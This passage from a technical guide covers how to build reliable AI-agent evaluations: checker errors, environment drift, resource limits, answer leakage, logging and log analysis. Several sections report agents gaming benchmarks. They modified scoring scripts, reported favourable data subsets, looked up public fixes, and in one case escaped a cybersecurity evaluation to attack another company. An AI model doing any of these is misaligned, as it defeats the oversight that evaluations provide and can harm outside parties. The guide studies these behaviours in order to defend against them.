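The risk grows if an agent can submit more than once. Suppose it submits three different boards, each with an unrelated fault that appears under one schedule in 10,000. Each board has a 37% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. The risk may grow further if the checker reveals which schedule caused a failure, because the agent can then fix that case alone and resubmit until its board passes on the sampled schedules without solving the puzzle in general.

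Limiting the number of submissions reduces this problem. An evaluator can also test the accepted solution on a second set of schedules, generated from a fixed seed that the harness did not use for earlier submissions. The verdict stays repeatable because the seed is fixed, and the agent has had no chance to adapt to the second set.

### Exploring every reachable state

If a system is small enough, a program can check every state it can reach instead of sampling. In *Parallel X*, McKee and colleagues translate each submitted board into TLA+, a language for describing systems that change step by step. They run TLC, a *model checker*, which starts from the initial state, finds every state one move away, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. It looks for deadlocks, collisions at a delivery point, and states in which too many packages have come from one thread or reached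 one delivery point. If TLC finds an error, it returns the sequence of moves that led to it.

The method is practical because many schedules pass through the same states. Three threads that take ten steps each can mix their steps in more than five trillion ways, but the threads have only 11³ = 1,331 combinations of positions. The state must also include the semaphores and packages, which raises the number of states. When McKee and colleagues checked students' solutions, TLC explored roughly 1,000 to 100,000 states per solution and took about 3 to 60 seconds.

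For a puzzle of this size, the full search gives a much stronger verdict than 10,001 simulations with little extra computation. It would have suited ParallelOPM, which used a single level with three threads. But the number of states multiplies with each added thread, so the method soon becomes impractical for larger programs. The verdict also depends on translating the game accurately into TLA+, since TLC could otherwise pass a board that fails when someone plays it.

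McKee and colleagues report that the older game's test function passed an incorrect solution about 33% of the time "in 30 testing iterations", which could mean two things. They may have run 30 tests, of which about 10 passed. The solution would then fail under about two thirds of schedules, and even a few more tests would probably expose it. Or an incorrect solution may have survived a whole series of 30 tests 33% of the time. It would then fail under only about 3.6% of schedules, since 0.964³⁰ ≈ 0.33, and a player could easily mistake it for a correct one. The first reading seems more natural, but confirming it would require the underlying test results.

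### Checking a formal proof

A proof can cover infinitely many cases. The agent writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The program doesn't need to judge whether the argument is persuasive, and it gives the same verdict every time.

An agent's proof can be valid and its solution still wrong if the statement it has to prove omits a requirement. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list, and the statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The evaluator must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, an agent could prove that two threads never deliver at the same time by closing every semaphore so that no thread runs.

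The evaluator should write the theorem statement in advance and prevent the agent from changing it. Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof or add their own assumptions, so the harness has to reject submissions that rely on either.

### Scoring on hidden data

Some tasks have no single correct result. For example, an agent may have to build a model that predicts the properties of chemicals, and any improvement counts. The harness can then hold back some data and measure how well the agent's model performs on them.

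Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Automating ML for Science* why an agent should not score its own work. In a pilot study, they gave agents the original code and data from published scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve the results. On 5 of 12 tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation, for example by reporting results for only a favourable part of the test data, modifying the scoring script or writing the final outputs directly into the code. The researchers then repaired the benchmarks, withheld the test data and had a separate agent score the submissions. Across the 25 tasks of the main study, an auditing model found no gaming.

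Hidden data were only one of several changes, so the study doesn't show how much they contributed. The auditors were also language models and could have missed something. But they had identified every known case of cheating in the pilot, and auditors based on three model families agreed on the runs the researchers rechecked.

Hiding the data doesn't help if the scoring formula is wrong. One checker in the *Veritas* audit scores agents on finding genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. It gives credit for genes that truly differ but has no penalty for false positives, so an agent could list every gene without losing points. Repeated scoring causes the same problem as repeated submissions in ParallelOPM, because an agent that sees its score on the hidden data after every change can gradually fit its work to that data.

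### When a checker rejects good work

In CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce the results of published research by running the original code. An agent that combined Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold scored 77.8% under automatic grading and 95.5% after people at Princeton University corrected the grading by hand and then declared the benchmark solved. Anthropic gives an example of the over-strict grading, in which the checker marked 96.12 as wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991. The correction added almost 18 points, more than the gap of about 16 points between this agent and the runner-up, so a fair comparison would require correcting the runner-up's grades by hand as well.

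Sometimes the instructions and the tests disagree. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, changed 28 tasks. In one of them, the instructions specified a query in PostgreSQL, but the tests required Spark SQL, a different SQL dialect. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares the pass rates before and after the update, averaged over all the agents tested. On two tasks that required a single file to work in two programming languages, the pass rates rose from 5% to 80% and from 5% to 67%. Another task had accepted bad outputs because a faulty build left its checker without the correct answer. Its pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

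The expected answer can itself be wrong. BIRD tests whether AI systems can turn questions into database queries. Zhu and colleagues report that 11.65% of its reference queries were incorrect in a sample of 500 tasks. They estimate the effect on a score *s* by assuming that a share *e* of all verdicts, both passes and failures, is wrong:

corrected score = (1 − e)s + e(1 − s)

This lowers the leading system's score from 74.9% to 69.1%. After also allowing for sampling error, they conclude that the system's true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th. The assumption is rough. A faulty reference seems more likely to reject a correct query than to accept an incorrect one, so the true score could also be higher than 74.9%.

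Finding wrongly rejected work takes time and expertise. Task contributors for *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, examined failed runs by GPT-6 Astra, and other reviewers checked their explanations against the logs and output files. They found that 9 of 168 runs, about 5%, had failed only because of grading errors. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 failed data-processing tasks in the same way and concluded that the benchmark's errors had made agents look less capable than they were.

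Reviewing only failed runs can only raise scores, because it can't show how often a checker accepts bad work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its audit of 150 failed runs. An evaluator who wants an unbiased estimate should examine a random sample of both passes and failures.

### How to test a checker

Developers can find many of these errors before testing any model. The simplest step is to submit a reference solution, which should pass. If it fails, the task, the environment or the checker is broken. Submitting several correct solutions that look different also helps, because a checker that accepts only one form will pass the reference solution and reject equally good alternatives.

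An agent that does nothing should fail every task. If it passes some, the developers should change those tasks or publish its score beside the other agents' scores. A random agent, which chooses among the permitted actions without reading the task, shows how often an agent can pass by luck. On a task with a yes-or-no answer, it would pass half the time. Maram described gpt-4o's moves in *Parallel* as indistinguishable from random placement, and running a random agent on the same board would test that description.

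The most informative tests of a checker use solutions that are nearly right. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, recorded people completing tasks and then cut each recording just before the last required step. The checker should accept the full recording and reject the shortened one. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, automatically makes small changes to working code to test whether the checker detects them. It also requires that a known correct solution pass and that the tested models not all get the same result. Only 57 tasks, or 63.3% of those on its leaderboard, met these standards.

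*TeamBench* also had three language models judge 285 runs and measured agreement using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.74 when the judges could see the checker's verdict but only 0.07 when they couldn't. The judges had mostly been following the checker, so their agreement was not independent evidence that its verdict was right.

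The sampling formula also gives the number of wrong solutions to try. If a checker rejects all 30 wrong solutions in a sample, we can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than about 10% of similar ones. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 wrong solutions, all rejected. These figures apply only to errors like the ones in the sample, so developers should add the mistakes that real agents make as they find them.

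## What must be fixed, reset and kept out of reach?

Even with a sound checker, two scores are comparable only if both agents worked under the same conditions. A team needs the following details to repeat an evaluation.

| Part | What to fix and report |
|---|---|
| Environment | A stored image, meaning a copy of all files and installed programs, from which every run starts |
| Tools | The exact version of each program and package the agent can use |
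| Reset | A procedure that removes everything an earlier run left behind, and a check that the starting state is right |
| Instructions | The full prompt and the definition of every tool |
| Scaffold | Its version, its settings and how it handles long conversations |
| Limits | Turns, time, processor cores and memory, and what happens when an agent reaches each limit |
| Random cases | The seed and the code that uses it |
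| Model | The dated identifier, the provider, the reasoning setting and the dates of the runs |
| Network | Every outside service the agent can reach |

Some of these are useless alone. ParallelOPM's seed, for example, reproduces its 10,000 random schedules only in combination with the code that draws them.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) controlled nearly everything in the table. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. Each run had its own *container* (an isolated environment with its own files) with four processor cores and 6 or 8 GB of memory. The agent could run up to 40 experiments of at most 120 seconds each, and the container had no network connection except to the model. The researchers scored the finished program on a million flights that no agent had seen. When they retrained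 some of the finished programs from scratch, the scores moved by only about 0.0002 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The only part they could not fix was the model, which they reached through hosted services.

### When the environment drifts

Some tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, send the agent to real websites. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to these sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. Many of the checkers looked for particular elements in a page's code, which disappeared when the site's owners redesigned the page. The researchers estimate that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. Since 13 tasks are 28% of 46, the estimate implies that the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task.

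XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes repairs to the OSWorld benchmark. The developers had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release in April 2024. Fifteen months later they had about 300 reported problems, which took a team of roughly ten people two months to fix. Some websites had begun to block automated visitors. An internet speed-test site had removed the export function that one task required, and tasks about future bookings had gone out of date. The lab had also stored files on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads of them when too many people used them.

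The lab changed many checkers to look at a page's address instead of its layout, replaced some heavily protected sites and marked the tasks most likely to break again. These repairs help, but a site's owners can change its addresses too. The lab also began building simulated web pages, the only one of these measures that closes the environment. XLANG Lab still warns on its *OSWorld* page that eight Google Drive tasks may fail during setup. The research group Epoch AI describes the successor, OSWorld 2.0, as a separate and harder benchmark of 108 tasks, so scores on the two are not comparable.

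Other faults came from the reset. One task starts with the cursor on the ninth line of a document, where the harness put it by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor was still loading, the key presses had no effect and the agent started in the wrong place. A slow computer could therefore lower an agent's score. The lab made the harness wait until the file had opened. A harness can also check the starting state before the agent's first turn and discard the run if that state is wrong.

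A reset can also fail by leaving too much behind. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, which left correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where the program being tested could read them.

XLANG Lab also noticed that people who found faults rarely reported them. Many repaired their own copies, and some changed tasks to get higher scores, so results published under the same benchmark name came from different tests. The lab now runs submitted agents itself for a verified leaderboard, which solves the problem of private copies but makes everyone depend on one team to keep the test running.

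### How memory limits change scores

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic enforced those amounts strictly, shutting down any container that exceeded its allowance, even for a moment. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that up to 6% of tasks then failed for reasons mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerated brief excesses.

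Anthropic then ran one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six different allowances. Tripling the recommended amounts cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but did not significantly change the success rate, because most of the runs that had hit these errors would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by a further 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. In total, the success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

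The extra successes came from approaches that a tight limit rules out. In one statistics task, some models start by installing many data-science packages, and under the strict limit they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. The memory limit therefore determines which approach succeeds, so agents run under different limits are not taking the same test.

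The effect of extra memory depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that evaluators state both the amount of memory each container is guaranteed and the higher amount at which the system shuts it down. The gap between the two should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in memory use but narrow enough that scores don't change by more than chance. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

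Time limits have a similar problem, because an agent with a limit of one hour gets fewer turns when the model responds slowly. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model was slower when many people were using it, but they did not measure the effect. Limiting turns or processor time instead avoids this problem. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each run 18,000 seconds of processor time, and time spent waiting for the model did not count towards it.

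### When the model changes or disappears

An evaluator can store an environment image for years, but a hosted model stays under its provider's control. While building a shared harness for nine benchmarks, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without changing its name or telling users (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). Services that pass requests on to several providers may also send them to copies whose weights have been rounded to different degrees. Even when the model stays the same, its interface can change, as when OpenAI removed a setting from o3 and o4-mini and broke several scaffolds.

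The choice of provider can also change a model's score. When Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different providers on a set of difficult science questions, every model's score varied. Some providers returned empty or shortened answers. One did not receive the reasoning setting, so its results were the same at low, medium and high. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could have concluded that extra reasoning did not help the model.

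Open weights allow an exact repeat only if the evaluator keeps a copy and runs it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested open-weight models but used hosted services, so they could not record which build answered each request. They also did not specify a reasoning setting, so each model used its default. A later team could send the same requests and get a different default.

Providers eventually retire their models. ParallelOPM can already no longer be repeated exactly through OpenAI's standard interface. An August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October as the shutdown date for o3-mini and o4-mini. By November, OpenAI had also scheduled shutdowns of gpt-5, gpt-5-mini and o3 for 11 December, gpt-4o, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 for 14 January 2027, and gpt-5.4-nano for 1 April. Of the OpenAI models ParallelOPM used, only gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.4-mini had no shutdown date. OpenAI promises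 at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January shutdowns three months ahead. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown.

Other teams can still check part of a study after its models are shut down. If the evaluator saved all submitted solutions, anyone with the checker can rescore them. Other teams can also run newer models in the same environment. But they can't collect more runs from the original models, so an evaluator who needs a larger sample has to collect it before the shutdown date. Hosted evaluation software can also be shut down. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to close on 30 November 2026 and directed users to another tool.

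### Why identical conditions can favour one model

In *Evaluating OpenAI's GPT Models Through a Game*, Maram acknowledges that models vary in how they handle tool definitions and how much they reason before acting, so even ParallelOPM's uniform setup may favour some of them.

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, shows how large the effect can be. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to retain their reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation grows too long. When OpenAI enabled both features, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games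 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about one sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's organisers later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in one adapted to OpenAI's interface. An evaluator who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

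Both comparisons covered only OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether the standard harness changed the ranking of different companies' models. Kapoor and colleagues provide some evidence that a shared scaffold can change such a ranking. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI models were more accurate with SeeAct, so using either scaffold for all the models would have favoured one company.

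Adapting the harness to each model carries a risk, since an evaluator can keep adjusting it until the score rises. In response to OpenAI's results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejected harnesses built for a particular benchmark but accepted general settings available to every user of a provider's interface, The Decoder reports. Chollet also noted that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now publishes two scores with separate labels. One compares models under the same interface, and the other measures what each model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

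A small study may not have the resources for two full sets of runs. It could instead give each model the same number of trial runs on a practice level, use them to choose that model's settings, and freeze those settings before the real test.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, in which agents located the correct answer in the published dataset or in a paper. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, kept its test files where the agent could access them, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks without solving any task.

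Answers can also leak through the scaffold. The official code for τ-bench included a scaffold whose worked examples came from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the results.

SWE-bench Pro uses real bugs that developers have already fixed, and many of the fixes are public. When Jain cut off access to these fixes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Composer 2.5, a model made by Jain's company, Cursor, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

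On a related benchmark covering several programming languages, the restriction reversed the ranking of Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.6. Composer 2.5 led with open access, 79.2% to 76.3%, but trailed under the restriction, 71.6% to 76.1%. Part of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation, because the stricter setup blocked most of the web.

The drop in score also understates how often agents looked up answers. According to an automated audit of the logs, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the fix.

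The simplest protection is to keep the tests and reference answers outside the environment and score a copy of the agent's work elsewhere after the run ends. Blocking the network is more reliable than telling the agent not to search. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did both. In ParallelOPM, the nine commands only changed, displayed or tested the board, so the models could not open a file or a web page. Environments that let an agent run its own code are much harder to close.

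Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an agent's escape from a cybersecurity evaluation had led to an attack on another company's systems. This is strong evidence that evaluators must verify that an environment is closed instead of assuming it. Before the first run and after every change to the setup, they can check that a harmless request to an outside address fails and that the agent's account cannot read the tests or change the checker.

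### Publishing the tasks or hiding them

Other teams can repeat an evaluation only if they have the environment. But once it is public, developers may train models on it, deliberately or because it ends up in their training data. A high score could then reflect preparation for that test.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) tests models on 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move that the model must find. A program generated the positions by playing random games and keeping suitable ones. Epoch AI keeps the game's name, the prompt, example positions and transcripts secret. Developers therefore can't easily prepare for the test, but outsiders also can't repeat it, look for mistakes in the answer key or judge whether the prompt is clear.

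An evaluator also can't keep a test fully secret when the model runs on someone else's servers, because it has to send the model every position. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service often gives weaker guarantees about data than a third party's, so evaluators may avoid it for private benchmarks. But the developer's service is the natural reference for how the model should perform, and Epoch AI found many of its errors on third-party services.

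ARC-AGI-3 is partly public. Anyone can play 25 of its games, but the official scores in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* come from a semi-private set. OpenAI was able to use the public games to trace its model's low score to the harness and measure the effect of changing it. An outsider could not have done this with Mystery Game Puzzles.

Environments that generate their own cases allow a similar compromise. Evaluators can publish the harness, the checker and the case generator, but keep the seeds for the scored cases secret until they retire the benchmark. Other teams could repeat the method on fresh cases, and check the original scores once the seeds are released. Developers could still train a model on thousands of generated puzzles, which would teach it to solve that kind of puzzle without necessarily improving it at anything else.

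## What should the log contain, and what can it show?

An evaluator can't recover details that the harness didn't save. The log should therefore let an outsider follow the run, check the verdict and investigate questions that nobody thought of before the run.

### What to record

For every turn, the harness should save the exact input sent to the model, the model's response, each action with its arguments, and the observation the environment returned. It should also save any errors, the token counts, the timings, and either the environment's state or what is needed to rebuild it. When the run ends, it should add the reason for stopping, the agent's submission, and the checker's verdict with the reasons for it.

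The log should contain the model's exact input, because a model often sees only part of what has happened. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, adds every event to a permanent log and builds the model's view of the history from it, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents. In *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of a language model playing games on a grid, the harness likewise kept the game record separate from the conversation, and sometimes cut parts of the conversation. An evaluator with only the game record might conclude that a model had ignored a warning that the harness had already removed from the conversation.

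The log should also record failed steps, including requests the harness had to repeat, submissions it blocked and runs that crashed. The checker's reasons should be specific. For a rejected *Parallel* board, they would include the checker's version, the first schedule under which the board failed and what went wrong. The harness can save these details without showing them to the agent.

### One turn of Parallel

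The record below is an invented example of a single turn. It uses the commands and arguments from *Evaluating OpenAI's GPT Models Through a Game*.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and turn | Run 7, turn 6 of 40 |
| Versions | Environment 1.2, prompt 4, dated model identifier |
| Input | Messages 1 to 14, stored in full |
| Reasoning summary | "Threads 1 and 3 share column 4, so I need another semaphore." |
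| Action 1 | `add_semaphore(row=4, col=3, initial_state="closed")` |
| Result 1 | Added as `sem_2` |
| Action 2 | `link_signal(signal_id="sig_5", target_id="sem_2")` |
| Result 2 | Error: there is no signal `sig_5` |
| Action 3 | `run_test()` |
| Result 3 | Failed at step 52: thread 3 is stuck at `sem_2`; test seed 318 |
| Board after the turn | `sem_2` added, no other change; fingerprint `e07b` |
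| Tokens | 9,412 input; 655 output, of which 512 reasoning |
| Times | Request sent 14:02:07.3; response received 14:02:15.9; actions finished 14:02:16.0 |
| Provider's request number | `req_81c2` |
| Submission and verdict | None in this turn |

The record shows that the model tried to link a signal that did not exist, so the new semaphore stayed closed and blocked a thread. The model's plan may have been sound, though the failed test alone would suggest it was wrong. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole board, which makes it easy to check later whether two boards are identical.

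### Replaying a run

In a deterministic environment, the harness doesn't need to save the full board after every turn. Each state follows from the previous state and the action:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The starting state, the rules *f* and the list of actions therefore determine every later state. To replay a run, a program loads the same version of the environment, resets it and applies the recorded actions in order, without calling the model. After each action it compares the new observation and fingerprint with those in the log. The first mismatch shows where the replay departed from the original.

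Any random step needs its own recorded seed. If `run_test` draws its timing from a shared random number generator, for example, one extra test changes the timing of all later tests. Storing a seed with each test, as in the sample record, prevents this. OpenHands can carry out several actions from one response at the same time, so its log would also need to record the order in which they took effect. When an environment is too complex to replay reliably, the harness can save complete copies of the state at intervals.

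Replay costs almost nothing because it doesn't run the model. Evaluators can use it to rescore old runs after fixing a checker or to compute a measure they hadn't planned. But it reproduces only what the agent did, and the model might produce a different action if it received the same input again.

An evaluator can also restore a run to a chosen moment, change one thing and have the model continue. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) used this approach to study why models repeat moves that have just failed. Eight small models were given the same positions in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, with and without a record of a failed attempt. On average, the record made the failed move about four times as likely per token. Nearly all of the increase remained when a neutral message replaced the failure message, so it came from having the move's text in the conversation. The effect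 was clear in four of the eight models, and one showed the opposite. An ordinary log could show that a model repeated a move, but not whether the record of the failure contributed.

### Formats and tools in current use

Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), automatically produces detailed logs, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists their contents. The entry for a model call includes the input messages, the available tools, the settings, the output and the number of retries. The entry for a tool call includes the arguments, the result and any error. Other entries cover commands on the isolated machine, changes to the state, the limit that stopped a run, and scores.

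By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, though an option saves them all. Inspect also shortens its records of commands on the isolated machine to 100 lines of input and 100 lines of output, so an evaluator may have to store longer inputs and outputs separately.

Full logs can be large because each request repeats the conversation so far. If each of 40 turns adds one page of text, the requests contain 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 pages, although only 40 are different. Newer versions of Inspect store repeated messages once and compress the files more efficiently, which makes the logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller. When someone corrects a score by hand, Inspect keeps the original score and can record who changed it and why.

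UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect lists eleven releases between 6 and 31 October, ending with version 0.3.287, and several of them fixed logging errors. Before one fix, an agent that edited an old message could alter inputs and outputs already in the log. Another fix corrected state changes that replayed wrongly, and a third closed a gap that let an agent's commands go unrecorded. Evaluators should save the Inspect version with every run and test that a few runs replay correctly before starting a large study.

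Reading thousands of logs requires other software. Inspect Scout searches and labels Inspect logs directly. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, has similar functions and can import Inspect logs.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a format for sharing evaluation results. The paper cites a Llama model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test, from evaluators who used different harnesses. In the format, one file describes who ran the evaluation, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what each score means. An optional second file holds individual responses, including an agent's messages and tool calls. The developers also provide software that converts results from Inspect and two other frameworks to this format.

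The project's database contains about 230,000 results, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, but many lack basic details. Model providers named the platform that served the model only 2% of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. The format is also less developed for agents than for single answers. In March 2026, the contributor elronbandel noted in *Draft Proposal* that the format had no standard way to describe how an agent's run ended. Evaluators who publish in this format should therefore keep the original logs as well.

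### Three threats and four principles

Kirgis and colleagues describe three ways in which pass/fail results can mislead.

The score may not reflect the agent's ability, a problem of *internal validity*. Researchers at Transluce improved an agent's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. The agent's ability may also not carry over to real use, a problem of *external validity*. Web agents that solve hard tasks may still get stuck on pop-ups. An agent can also score well while behaving dangerously. Some customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount.

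The researchers propose four principles for analysing logs:

1. Decide which of the three problems to investigate. In a search for rare, dangerous actions, the priority is not to miss any, since people can discard false alarms by hand. An estimate of how a behaviour affects success has to limit both kinds of error.
2. Confirm that the logs contain what the analysis needs. Nobody can judge whether an agent broke its instructions without seeing them in full.
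3. Write a rubric, a step-by-step rule for assigning labels, and compare its results with human labels on runs that played no part in writing it.
4. Relate the labels to the outcomes. Compare how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, but don't claim that it caused the outcome without an experiment.

*Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (2026) illustrates the problem behind the fourth principle. Agents that compiled their code at least once produced a correct program in 90 of 108 cases (83%), while agents that never compiled did so in 5 of 67 (7%). The paper concludes that the cycle of acting and checking is highly effective. But one weak model accounted for 29 of the 67 cases without compiling, and another weak model almost never compiled, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between strong and weak models. Comparing runs by the same model would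 be fairer, and randomly requiring some runs to compile would be a better test.

### The τ-bench airline case

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. They used logs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all run with the same simple scaffold.

The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger models did relatively badly, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. They used what they found to write a rubric. Two judging models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the logs of failed runs along with the airline's policy and the expected answer. The judges used the rubric to check whether the agent had broken the policy or ignored the customer's request. If it had done neither, they looked for a fault in the task that could explain the failure. The researchers then checked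 the tasks by hand.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors; in one, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

The researchers measured success with pass^5, the chance that an agent passes a task in all five runs. Averaged over the 13 models, it was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. These averages imply that agents almost never passed a faulty task all five times. The average model passed the equivalent of 10.4 tasks overall and 10 sound ones, which leaves 0.4 of the 25 faulty tasks, or 1.6%.

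Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark's scores missed about half of the agents' capability. The faulty tasks clearly lowered the scores, but the exact amount is uncertain because agents might do better or worse on those tasks, once repaired, than on the other 25. The rubric covered only failed runs, so it could not identify undeserved passes, such as those of an agent that does nothing.

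The second part of the study used the 13 of the 25 sound tasks in which the simulated customer is told to press the agent to break the policy. A judging model identified the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them on pass^5 alone would have missed this difference. However, 13 tasks is a small sample, and newer models have replaced both.

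### Objections to log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfect benchmark would reduce the need for log analysis, but they argue that evaluators can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks become longer and agents more capable. The airline case supports them, because people were still finding faults in the benchmark after many teams had used it. Most of the faults in that case were in the tasks, so one could argue that developers should build better benchmarks instead of studying logs. That argument is stronger for a small puzzle with nine commands and an exhaustive checker, where the verdict is already reliable and the log serves mainly to explain it.

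Another objection is that only outcomes matter in the real world. If an agent succeeds by an unexpected route, it has shown a useful ability, and evaluators can test for safety separately. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. A shortcut that works in the test may fail after a small change to the environment, and only the log shows whether the agent used one. This answer is convincing when the checker covers only part of what users care about. If an agent produces a formal proof of exactly the right statement, how it found the proof matters much less.

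Log analysis also has its own costs and errors, since it often relies on language models as judges. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the task. They also argue that reading a few logs closely is more useful than doing extra runs. A judge's reliability still depends on the behaviour it is looking for, so evaluators have to measure the judge's accuracy.

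### Turning a log into a measure

To measure how thoroughly agents test their solutions in *Parallel*, an evaluator can count the tests passed between the last change to the board and submission. This is more informative than counting all `run_test` calls before the first submission, because an agent could run ten tests, move a semaphore and submit the new board untested. For gpt-5's rejected solution, the count would show how many of its 34 passes were for the board it submitted. The evaluator also has to decide how to count blocked submissions, and should report runs that never reached a submission separately.

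A program can apply such definitions without a judge. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a study of models playing Chinese chess, used fixed rules to sort 15,318 turns into patterns, such as making a move directly. Models did this in 45.6% of turns, and in 85.4% when they received less information about the board. A similar rule could count how many of gpt-5-mini's 25 requests for the state of the board followed a change. Someone should still work out each measure by hand for a few runs, because the program may have mistakes.

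Other labels require judgement, such as whether a model planned for only one order of events. The evaluator should first set aside some runs and use the rest to write the rubric. Two people then label the set-aside runs independently, without seeing each other's labels, the model's name or, if possible, the verdict. Simple agreement can look high by chance, which kappa corrects for:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

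Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did.

For example, *SABER* had separately searched the same 50 airline tasks for faults, and its labels matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41, so pₒ = 0.82. The two teams flagged 24 and 25 tasks, which gives pₑ = 0.50 and κ = 0.64. The table compares *SABER* and the two judging models with the labels of Kirgis and colleagues. *Precision* is the share of flagged tasks that were faulty by those labels, and *recall* is the share of faulty tasks that were flagged.

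| Labels from | Tasks flagged | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SABER* | 24 | 82% | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 72% | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

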